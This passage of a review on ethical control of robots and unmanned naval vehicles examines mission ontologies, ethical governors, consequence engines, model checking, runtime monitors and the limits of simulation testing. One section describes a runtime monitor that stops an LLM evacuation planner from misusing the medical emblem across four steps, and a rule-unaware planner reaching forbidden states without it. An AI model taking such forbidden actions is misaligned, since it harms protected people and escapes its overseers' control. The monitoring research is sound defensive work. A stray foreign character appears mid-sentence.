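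| Intended result | Drones damage or sink the hospital ship | Commander refuses, and drones search for the real attackers |

The constraints require the drones to identify the contact and to get a person's permission before using lethal force. The AVCL file has no constraint elements and encodes these requirements as ordinary goals in the mission graph, so the protection depends entirely on the order of the goals. Brutzman and colleagues concluded that an adversary can easily exploit simple reactions, and that ethical control makes the defence more effective as well as safer.

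The first half of that lesson is convincing even without a simulation, because the only test in the immediate version is the signal's strength, which the opponent controls. Anyone who knows the threshold can trigger an attack with a strong enough transmitter.

The comparison does not show how often real drones would be fooled. In the immediate version, a strong signal always leads to an attack because no other branch exists. In the other version, the hospital ship is safe because the commander in the story refuses the attack. If the commander agreed, the same graph would lead to an attack.

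Even the results are labels that the planners wrote. Brutzman's file describes the attack goal as "Terrorist boat stopped, sunk", but the goal names no target. The movement goal before it lists the hospital ship as the vessel to meet, and the opponent's ship appears only in a comment that software ignores. If a commander approved the attack, neither goal would direct the drones away from the hospital ship and towards the terrorists.

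The identification step has no effect on the route either. Whether or not the drones identify the contact, the next goal is to ask the commander. This design is cautious, but the quality of the commander's decision depends on the information sent with the question. As a hypothetical example, suppose the drones wrongly identify the hospital ship as hostile in 20% of such attacks, and the commander approves half of those cases and refuses all others. The opponent would still succeed 10% of the time. The project measured neither the misidentification rate nor the approval rate.

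The approval goal is also ambiguous. AVCL has no goal type for requesting permission, so Brutzman used one called MonitorTransmissions and described it as "Contact operational commander". If this goal succeeds, the drones attack. The planners meant success to mean that the commander had approved, but a programmer could reasonably take it to mean that the drones had reached the commander. Under that reading, the drones would attack even if the commander clearly refused. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged that this goal type needs to distinguish sending from receiving and proposed a checkpoint to make such decisions clearer, which seems essential for any armed mission.

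All of this assumes that the drones follow the diagram. In the published file, the branch error described earlier sends them straight from movement to attack, so both versions attack the hospital ship without asking anyone. Running the file and comparing the result with the diagram would have exposed the error, so it seems that nobody did this.

The diagram's claim that ethical control "accelerates defense" has even weaker support. The second version adds two goals before any attack, one of which involves waiting for a person. It may still save time overall, because the drones do not waste effort on a friendly ship while the attackers escape. But the comparison does not time either version. It also leaves out the case of a real warship, in which the extra steps could lead to deaths. A fair test would include both real and false threats and count wrongful attacks, missed threats and delays.

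Brutzman and colleagues mention the bombing of the USS Cole in Yemen in 2000 as a historical parallel. Al-Qaeda attackers approached the destroyer in a small boat that looked harmless but was packed with explosives, the opposite of the hospital-ship case. Brutzman and colleagues note that the Cole's rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. More checks before firing help against a decoy, but they might have made the Cole's crew even slower to respond.

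### What the project completed

The Naval Postgraduate School's project page links to most of the files for each mission. Together with the group's reports and logs, it gives this picture:

| | Sailor overboard | Lifeboat | Pirates | Hospital ship, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Yes | Yes | Yes, in three parts | Yes |
| AVCL file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
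| Results of the three queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generated Lisp and Prolog code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reported rehearsal with a person | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paths tried automatically | 81 | 1,363 | 2,000, then stopped | 93 for each version |
| Physics-based simulation | Screenshot, with an update in progress | Map layout | Map layout | Map layout |

The automatic path test came after the project. A "yes" for the queries means that they ran, but they may have missed some faults.

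The state of the simulations is unclear because the group's accounts differ. The August 2020 report states that the project completed all its tasks, including showing working simulations, and refers to "simulated evidence of correctness for all exemplar missions". Yet the same page says that every mission still needs a demonstration of the method, and that confirmation in AUV Workbench, the group's vehicle simulator, is "advancing steadily".

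*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020), a presentation given a few weeks later, is more cautious. It marks the sailor simulation "UPDATE IN PROGRESS" and lists completing the missions as a next step. The report states that the finished missions demonstrate the method's logical soundness, whereas the slides say that they are expected to. Some of the slides may be older than the report. Still, the safest conclusion is that the project produced orders and map layouts for all four missions, but did not publish a complete simulated run of each one with its constraints.

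Brutzman and colleagues left a long list of further work, including:

- demonstrating the method on every mission, including ethical checks with the ontology
- defining vehicles, their features and constraints more formally in the ontology
- adding goal types, since "SampleEnvironment" is an awkward name for scanning the area for ships
- showing the four missions running in AUV Workbench and recording videos of them
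- testing the approach in field experiments and further missions

The report's main conclusion is that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders, but the project's evidence mostly concerns the orders themselves. The project showed that people can write four quite different missions in one format and convert them automatically into several others, which is useful. It did not test the sensors, navigation and communications that a robot would need to follow those orders correctly.

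### Later additions to the repository

The group continued to work on its tools after the project ended. Besides Cefalu's path test, the group reran the conversions and queries with newer software, according to a Naval Postgraduate School change record. The four scenarios stayed the same.

By December 2021, the group had shifted its attention towards data. In a briefing that month, it described ways to record and replay information from unmanned vehicles and proposed turning the school's field experiments into a test range for the armed services, industry and allies. Such recordings could eventually supply the evidence that the four missions lack, such as how often a robot misidentifies a ship.

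The project page still describes its simulation display as an "initial exemplar", and its table of missions has no row for simulation results. At a workshop in March 2022, Brutzman and Blais led a discussion about how to measure ethical supervision. They warned that engineers tend to measure what they know how to measure and then draw overly broad conclusions.

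## Checking ethical constraints while the robot runs

The naval scheme depends on software that detects a coming breach and reports it in time, but that software was largely untested in the four test missions. Other researchers have concentrated on detecting and reporting breaches, mostly using small laboratory robots and simulations. Their programs range from one that simply blocks forbidden actions to one that runs a simulator on the robot to predict who will get hurt.

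### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the software proposes lethal force, the governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and against obligations from the rules of engagement alone. The attack goes ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. A robot with no orders to attack a target therefore holds its fire, even if no prohibition protects the target.

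Arkin's group at Georgia Tech tried a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its ordinary software proposes an attack. This prohibition applies:

(target identified) and (target near a cultural landmark)

The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and the drone continues its mission. In another scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The orders require attacks on convoys, so the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm. It rejects a bomb drop that would damage the hospital and selects one that spares both buildings but may kill people in the taxi.

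A table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage determines whether the taxi is an acceptable loss. At necessity level 1 the drone may cause no collateral damage, and at level 2 it may cause a little. The group invented these values for the demonstration, but in a real system they would contain most of the moral judgement about proportionality. The group also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. The scenarios therefore show that the logic runs, but not that a drone could apply it in a war.

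Like the condition "no civilians detected" discussed earlier, the landmark prohibition is unsafe when information is missing. If the drone's map leaves out the cemetery, nothing forbids the attack.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that ethical software must be able to start actions as well as veto them, since a robot can let a person come to harm by doing nothing. For example, a robot whose governor can only veto actions could stand still while someone walked into a hole.

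### One decision by the consequence engine

The hole is the standard example in Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Their "consequence engine" is a simulator that tries out each possible next action before the robot commits to one. Suppose a person is walking towards the hole and a robot is nearby. The engine then works as follows:

1. It takes the current positions of the robot, the person and the hole.
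2. It simulates each action the robot could take, along with the person's likely movement.
3. It rates the predicted harm to each of them, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
4. It applies a rule to the ratings and passes the acceptable actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which selects one.

| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to person | Predicted result |
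|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine forwards the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it forwards the actions that are least harmful to the person. Here the person's safety rating differs between actions, so the engine forwards only "ahead right". The robot causes a minor collision to prevent a fall, although two other actions would have been completely safe for the robot.

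The second half of the rule ignores harm to the robot. If two actions both saved the person but one sent the robot into the hole, the engine would pass both to the controller, which might choose the one that harms the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, fixed this with a version that keeps the actions that are best for people and then, among those, the ones that are best for the robot.

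### Two robots in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, so the rescuer could save one by blocking its path.

The engine had half a second for each decision. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in that time. It looked 10 seconds ahead for each action, so it could test about 30 actions, which the group spread over a grid of points around the hole and the goal. The engine ran on a laptop, and a camera system tracked every robot, so the rescuer needed almost no sensing of its own.

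| Robots in danger | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | Rescuer always avoided the hole |
| One | Not stated | Rescuer always saved it |
| Two | 33 | Saved at least one in about 58% of runs, and both in 9% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to 19 runs and 3 runs, so in 14 runs the rescuer saved neither robot. In some of these it hesitated because both robots were heading for the hole from the same distance, and the engine made a new decision every half second without favouring either. The rescuer tried to reach both and arrived too late to save either. Winfield (2014) describes one such run as "really great dithering" in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*.

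Chance played a large part in the successful runs. The robots never started at exactly the same time or place, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other and sent the rescuer towards it. The 58% figure would probably have been lower if the starts had been better synchronised.

A submarine with ships approaching from both sides could make the same mistake by turning first one way and then the other. An obvious remedy is to keep the first choice unless another becomes clearly better. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) uses a related rule on NAO humanoid robots, in which the engine imposes its best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2. This prevents needless switching, but it would not settle a tie between two people in danger, because neither rescue would beat the other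 by 0.2.

Vanderelst and Winfield wanted their robot to follow the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last. They ran four experiments and plotted five trials of each:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal is a dangerous spot | Went to the safe spot instead |
| A "person" orders it to the dangerous spot | Obeyed |
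| The "person" walks towards the dangerous spot | Blocked the way, then resumed its own goal |
| The same, but the robot has orders to go elsewhere | Blocked the way, then obeyed |

All four results fit the laws, but the scoring formula does not guarantee that the robot will obey them. It rates safety from 0 to 1. When nobody has given an order, an action's score is the robot's own safety if the person's predicted safety is above 0.75, and the person's safety otherwise. Suppose a rescue would leave the person at 0.9 and the robot at 0.2, while doing nothing would leave the person at 0.5. The rescue scores 0.2 and doing nothing scores 0.5, so the robot lets the person come to harm. The experiments did not expose this problem because the engine predicted that an unprotected "person" would walk all the way to the dangerous spot, which gives the lowest possible score.

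Nallur also worries that a small change in this robot's code, even a typing error, could completely reverse its priorities. A handful of successful trials cannot rule out such errors.

### Proving that the engine chooses correctly

Model checking can rule out some of them. A model checker is a program that explores everything another program could do and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine in a form a model checker could handle, and first placed it in a simplified world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might step towards it.

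The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a person never fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person. It could not prove that nobody ever fell. One of the two people never fell, but the other did with a probability of 0.71875, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and that person. That figure reflects the layout of the grid and the robot's route more than the quality of its ethical rule.

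Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and tested the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions and four possible outcomes:

- a person falls into the hole
- the robot falls into the hole
- a person is in a collision
- the robot is in a collision

Any of the outcomes could accompany any action, so there are 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. The checker examined them all and proved, among other things, that if the engine selects an action that lets a person fall, every other action would also have let a person fall.

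This proof is much stronger evidence than 33 runs with e-pucks, but it covers only how the engine chooses between actions. It assumes that the outcomes supplied by the test environment are correct. If a tracking error makes the simulator predict that the person will walk past the hole, every action gets a harm rating of 0 for the person, and the engine may choose "stand still". The person then falls, even though the engine has done exactly what the checker proved it would do. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit because the real world is so unpredictable. They aim to prove that a robot's reasons for acting are sound, not that its actions always turn out well.

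The proof also applies to the rebuilt engine, not to the program that drove the e-pucks, which used a different scoring method. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can select a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones.

### A correct program with the wrong rule

Even when the ratings are accurate and the software follows its rule, the result can be bad. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity, so the software could not turn on the lights to get people out.

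At night, people could leave only if the lights were on. The lights were therefore a bad effect used as a means to a good one, and the principle ruled out the evacuation, even though its total value was 10 − 1 = 9. The model is short and looks sensible, so a resident or a fire officer could easily have approved it.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough, and that designers should also test the rules on situations with a known right answer. In one such test, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The available landing sites could be any combination of an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. A model checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

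Naval planners could use the same approach on a mission graph. A commander would write down a few situations in which the right next goal is obvious, such as a broken beacon on the way home, and a program would check that the graph leads to that goal in each case.

### Replanning through an ontology

In the naval scheme, the ontology is used only before the robot leaves. *Ontological framework for high-level task replanning for autonomous robotic systems* (Bernardo, Sousa and Gonçalves, 2025) describes an ontology that is also used during the mission, so that a robot can find another way to finish its job when the original plan fails.

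The robot executes its plan as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of actions, conditions and fallbacks. While the robot works, a monitor checks that the plan is still feasible. If a step fails, the software classifies the failure and uses rules to select a response. It can repeat the last action, substitute an equivalent task, drop the failed task, ignore the failure or call a person. A planning program then writes a new tree. After three failed attempts to replan, the system switches to a more general recovery procedure.

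Bernardo and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot in a laboratory laid out as a small factory. The robot had to bring a box from a warehouse to workstation 1, but the box was missing. The software sent the ontology two SPARQL queries, one for where boxes of that type were and one for how many each workstation needed to keep working:

| Location | Boxes there | Minimum needed | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
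| Workstation 1 | 5 | 20 | None |
| Workstation 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Workstation 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Workstations 2 and 3 both had boxes to spare. Workstation 2 was closer, so the new plan sent the robot there.

The minimum stock works like a constraint, since it stops the robot from supplying one workstation by leaving another short. However, the software compares the minimum with the stock before the robot collects anything, so Workstation 2 would still qualify if the robot needed six boxes, even though taking them would leave the workstation one box below its minimum. The check also depends on accurate records. An inaccurate inventory caused the original failure, and the new plan relies on the same knowledge base.

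In the other test, somebody moved cardboard walls to block the way to a warehouse, and a more urgent order for a cylinder arrived. The robot's navigation software reported that it could not find a path. The ontology then supplied the location of a cylinder, and the planner combined both deliveries into one new plan.

Bernardo and colleagues do not report how long the queries or the replanning took, or how many trials they ran. The tests show that the method can work on a real robot, but not how often it works or whether it is fast enough for an emergency.

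Replanning also conflicts with the naval group's principle that nothing should change the meaning of orders after a commander approves them. A robot that substitutes workstation 2 for the warehouse carries out a plan that nobody has read. This hardly matters when the robot is moving boxes, but it would if the plan involved a search area near a shipping lane. As a compromise, the commander could approve a list of substitutes in advance and let the robot select only from that list.

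### Monitors that remember earlier steps

Many constraints depend on what a robot has already done as well as what it is doing now. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give an example with a language model that plans medical evacuations by calling other software. It takes four steps:

1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
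2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a medical flight.
3. It changes the written description of the cargo to mention ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each step looks acceptable by itself, but together they misuse the medical emblem. The monitor keeps a record of earlier steps and combines checks on place, time and text. It tries each step on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it, so it can block step 4 before the aircraft crosses.

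In the simulations, the three kinds of check together stopped every attack with no false alarms, while any one or two alone let a substantial share through. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a planner that did not know the rules. It reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. About four in five of the missions that the monitor interrupted still ended acceptably.

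These results are strong, but they concern a program that issues requests, not one that steers a vehicle. The monitor also treats any statement about an object's location as false if no location is recorded. An unmapped missile launcher therefore never counts as "too close" to a landing zone, which is the same weakness as the cemetery missing from the drone's map.

Robot plans can also hide a breach because an instruction such as "go to the store room" does not list the places the robot will pass through. *GARV* (2026) breaks such instructions into smaller steps before checking them. In 28 test cases, this raised the average plan length from 1.21 to 2.86 actions and the average checking time from 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds. Those times exclude breaking down the plan, so the full delay is longer.

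Monitors can themselves contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs are about the same code that runs, which avoids the gap between Dennis and colleagues' rebuilt engine and the original. However, the safety thresholds come from a separate file, so a proof about the code does not show whether a limit of 50 centimetres should have been 80.

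Engineers have also tried monitors on physical robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 written requirements covering, for example, collisions and grip force. Tests in simulation and on hardware showed that monitors could detect faults the engineers had introduced deliberately. The report's closest case to the naval example is a small underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables using sonar, a behaviour tree and run-time monitors.

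### How fast a check has to be

A slow check can be useless. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, warns that the time spent on diagnosing a problem may allow the very collision that the check was meant to prevent. For the submarine, the delay can be converted into the distance that an approaching ship covers at 10 metres per second:

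| Check | Time | Distance the ship covers |
|---|---|---|
| GARV's monitor, smaller steps | 0.69 ms | 7 mm |
| Consequence engine on e-pucks | 0.5 s | 5 m |
| Ethical layer on NAO robots | About 1 s | About 10 m |

None of these delays matters much when the limit is 1,000 metres, but half a second could be far too long for a robot arm beside a person's hand. At sea, most of the delay comes from detecting the ship and turning the submarine.

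*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for every monitored condition. For a submarine with a top speed of 4 metres per second and a ship heading straight for it, the entries might be:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Stay at least 1,000 m from any ship |
| Signal and update rate | Sonar range, every 5 seconds |
| Threshold | Ship within 3,000 m |
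| Response and deadline | End the goal with a constraint outcome and start moving away within 50 seconds |
| Authority | Submarine acts alone, and the commander reviews the log |

According to the earlier calculation, this submarine has to start moving by the time the ship is 2,500 metres away. The ship takes 50 seconds to cover the 500 metres between the threshold and that point, which sets the deadline.

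The same paper warns that stale data can make monitors fail. If the sonar freezes while it shows a ship at 3,500 metres, the reported range never falls below the 3,000-metre threshold and the monitor never responds, even though the ship is actually at 2,500 metres after 100 seconds. To prevent this, the software can assume that the ship has kept approaching since the last reading and subtract 10 metres for every second. The estimated range then reaches the threshold after 50 seconds, which leaves the submarine 50 seconds to get moving before the ship reaches 2,500 metres.

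## What simulated tests can establish about real deployments

Most of the evidence for these checks comes from simulators and small laboratory arenas, but a commander has to decide whether a submarine will stay within its limits at sea. A failure in simulation is fairly good evidence of a real fault, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety, however many runs are tested.

### What a failed run shows

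If a simulated submarine comes within 600 metres of a ship, under conditions it could well meet at sea, that single run casts serious doubt on the claim that the submarine always keeps 1,000 metres away. The planner can then replay the run to test a fix without endangering anyone. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, also lists automatic scoring among the advantages of simulation.

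Faults in the mission graph are the most likely to carry over from simulation to real deployments. The skipped approval step in the hospital-ship mission would be the same fault in a simulator and at sea, because it is in the orders and does not depend on water or sonar.

Faults that depend on movement and sensing carry over less reliably. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers took two tests that a self-driving car had failed in simulation and repeated them on a track. The car broke the safety rule in five of the eight runs. In one run, the car braked, then kept inching forward while the test pedestrian hesitated, and finally hit it. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers recognised the simulated failures from their real industrial robots, though one engineer would still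 retest in the real world.

### Missing constraints and weak sensors

A simulated run can also pass because the submarine's orders omit a necessary limit. The checking program only compares the submarine's track with the limits in those orders. If the planner forgot about fishing nets, the submarine could tear through a net in every run and still pass. More likely, the simulated sea contains no nets, because whoever built it forgot them too.

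Sensors cause a different problem. The example mission requires the submarine to detect ships within 5,000 metres, and suppose the simulator gives its sonar exactly that range. In the real water that day, the sonar detects ships only at 2,000 metres. A ship heading straight for a stationary submarine at 10 metres per second then leaves much less warning before it breaks the 1,000-metre standoff:

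(2,000 m − 1,000 m) ÷ 10 m/s = 100 s

| | Sonar range 5,000 m | Sonar range 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a breach | 400 s | 100 s |
| Closest distance, submarine at 2 m/s | 1,000 m | 400 m |
| Closest distance, submarine at 4 m/s | 2,000 m | 800 m |

Both submarines pass every simulated run but break the rule at sea. The faster one has to start moving when the ship is 2,500 metres away, 50 seconds before its sonar detects anything.

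The ontology gives no warning either, since it still records the vehicle as able to recognise a coming breach. More simulated runs would not help, because each would use the same wrong range.

### Different physics and unfamiliar situations

Even with perfect sensors, a vehicle may move differently from its model. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that has trouble opening a drawer. When engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the robot's logs and a scan, the robot opens the drawer easily. They then pull on the real drawer with a force-measuring gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch. The simulated drawer lacks both because a scan captures the drawer's shape but not the force needed to open it.

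A simulation might omit barnacles on a submarine's hull. If they cut its top speed from 2 metres per second to 1.8, its closest distance to the approaching ship falls from 1,000 metres to 5,000 × 1.8/10 = 900 metres, even though the sonar, software and orders are exactly as tested.

A simulator also has to get right how often each situation occurs. Software engineers call this the operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall failure rate as an average over kinds of situation, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose that a submarine breaks a constraint on 0.01% of missions in open water and 2% of missions near a harbour, and that one mission in ten is near a harbour:

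0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 0.21%

If the navy moves the submarine to a coast where half its missions are near a harbour, the rate at which it breaks a constraint rises to about 1%, almost five times what it was, even though the vehicle has not changed.

Some situations are missing from the profile because nobody thought of them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives examples from driving, such as people carrying umbrellas and new kinds of road furniture. In another example, a car misidentifies a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus as a pedestrian crossing the road.

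### Opponents and late answers

Average results across situations are misleading when an opponent chooses the situation. A weakness that appears in one run in 1,000 is rare when conditions are random, but an opponent who discovers it can exploit it every time. A scripted simulated attacker, like the one in the hospital-ship scenario, does not search for such weaknesses.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compares guided and unguided searches for patches of image noise that would send a small rover off course. A neural network steers the rover from camera images. In simulation, 54% of the noise patterns produced by the unguided search sent the rover off course (the median over repeated searches). The勝 guided search, which refined earlier patterns and concentrated on the parts of the image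 that most affected the steering, reached 70%. The guided search relied on access to the network, which a real opponent might not have.

Simulations can easily leave out human delay. In the naval group's rehearsals, the program pauses until a person replies, and no ship moves in the meantime. At sea, a ship approaching at 10 metres per second covers 1,200 metres while a commander takes two minutes to answer. A ship that the sonar detected at 5,000 metres would then be 3,800 metres away, and the faster submarine could still get clear, but one detected at 2,000 metres would be only 800 metres away.

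The same thing happens when software responds slowly. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested a robot arm controlled by a language model, and paused the simulation while the model computed. On the real table, the arm held still while the model computed, and the median trial took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for a controller that responds directly to camera images. The wait does no harm when the task is to put a toy in a bin, but the ship would have travelled almost two kilometres in 197 seconds.

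### How much a clean record proves

Some doubt would remain even if the simulator were perfect, because any number of clean runs could be luck. If the true breach rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the breach rate were any higher, at least one run would probably have shown a breach. A fault that affects one mission in 10,000 would still have about a 74% chance of going undetected in 3,000 runs (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

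The 3/n formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each situation comes up as often in testing as in use. The naval group's automatic test of 2,000 paths through the pirate mission met neither condition, because every path began with the same 24 successes. A program that searches for breaches does not meet them either, since it favours dangerous conditions. Finding no breaches in a good search is probably more reassuring than finding none in the same number of random runs, but the formula cannot be used to calculate how much more.

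Zhao and colleagues show that targeted testing helps when the vehicle's weakness lies in a situation that rarely comes up in use, but can do worse than random testing when the weakness lies in a common situation and the testers spread their runs evenly over many others. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding dozens of such faults would look impressive, but fixing them would hardly make the next mission safer.

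### Adding the gap between simulator and sea

The 0.1% bound applies to simulated missions. To extend it to real missions at sea, we need to measure how much the two differ. One measure is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. For example, if a ship comes within two kilometres on 10% of simulated missions and 15% of real ones, d is at least 0.05.

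A breach is one of these events, so its real probability can exceed its simulated probability by at most d:

real breach rate ≤ simulated breach rate + d

With d = 0.05, the bound after 3,000 clean runs becomes 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.

| Clean simulated runs | Bound in the simulator | Bound at sea if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

The tests in the last row took a thousand times as much computing as those in the second and lowered the bound at sea by only a tenth of a percentage point.

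Planners rarely know d, because it covers every event that could happen on a mission, including rare ones. To keep the bound at sea near 0.2%, they would have to show that d is no more than about 0.001. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of real missions, and 3,000 real missions with no breach would give a bound of 0.1% without a simulator. Comparing only the breach rates would require knowing the real breach rate, which is what planners are trying to find out.

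The value of d also depends on which outcomes are counted. Hickok compared two controllers for the arm on 906 tasks each. One was trained and tested on the real table, the other in simulation. Hickok sorted their failures on the spatial tasks into three types (wrong object, failed grasp and poor placement) and found a total variation distance of 0.13 between the two distributions of failures. But the controllers succeeded on 61% and 45% of all the tasks, so a distance that also counted success would be at least 0.16. Part of this difference comes from the controllers' training, not from the simulator.

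Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical test that accepts a simulator if its failure rate is close enough to the real one. In their made-up example, a driverless car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but these figures give only 83%. Another 2,000 simulated runs raise the confidence to 91%, and the simulator passes only after the engineers improve it. Extra runs reduce the random error in the simulated rate but cannot remove the simulator's bias.

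This comparison works for near misses because they are fairly common. But suppose a submarine completes 50 missions at sea without a breach, and the simulator shows none either. The results match, but the real breach rate could still be as high as 3/50, or 6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a sample this small can lead testers to approve a simulator that is wrong in the same direction as the sample. They would also want evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound.

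### Robot tests that ran in both places

Some recent studies avoid the problem of estimating d by running the same tests in simulation and on a real robot. Sohail and colleagues chose 60 of their noise patterns, half of which had sent the simulated rover out of bounds. They tried each pattern once on the real rover and compared the result with two simulated runs:

| | Real rover went out of bounds | Real rover stayed in bounds |
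|---|---|---|
| **Simulated rover went out of bounds** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulated rover stayed in bounds** | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of comparisons where the simulator showed a failure. It also failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulator showed a clean run, so a clean run predicted real success little better than chance.

Hickok found much the same with a different robot and task. Five controllers each attempted 45 arrangements of household objects, first in simulation and then on a real arm with the objects in matching positions.

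| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked the five controllers correctly but overestimated how often each would succeed. Of the 126 attempts that succeeded in simulation, 57 (45%) failed on the real arm. Of the 99 that failed in simulation, only 10 succeeded on the real arm. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of the nine real ones.

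Both experiments used difficult tests, and the real robots failed 72% and 65% of them, so the results don't show that half of all clean simulations are misleading. If real failures are rare, most clean runs will be correct even in a poor simulator. In the 2020 study of the self-driving car, 93.3% of the track runs that simulation had marked as safe or marginally safe were safe. But one of these tests came much closer to an accident than simulation had predicted, with a minimum distance of 1.94 metres instead of 5.85.

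Other studies find that simulators are better at comparing controllers than at predicting how often each will succeed. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two controllers in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were wrong by 31 percentage points on average. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one controller stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. *DREAM* (2026) also reports a simulator that underestimated success rates, mostly by 7 to 14 percentage points. Because Hickok's simulator overestimated success, engineers cannot apply the same correction to every simulator.

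Researchers often summarise the agreement between simulated and real scores with a correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation as high as 0.989. But a high correlation does not rule out large errors. A simulator whose scores were always 20 points too high would have a correlation of 1, and the dish-stacking test has a correlation of 0.883 despite an error of 66 points for one controller. The correlation can also be unstable when the controllers perform about equally well in reality, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026).

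A high correlation helps an engineer choose between two search programs, but it is much less useful to a commander, who needs to know whether the better program breaks a constraint on 0.1% of missions or on 5%. These robots also worked on land, mostly at tables, where the surroundings are far easier to measure than under water.

### When a learned model drives the robot

The naval scheme relies on each goal using a vetted behaviour, meaning one that people have good reason to trust the vehicle to carry out. If engineers wrote the procedure for "search an area", they can read it and prove, for example, that it always ends. A learned controller turns camera or sonar data into movements using numbers set during training. With no written procedure to read, engineers mostly have to vet it by trying it on a sample of situations. The sampling problem then applies separately to each goal in the mission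 graph that uses a learned controller.

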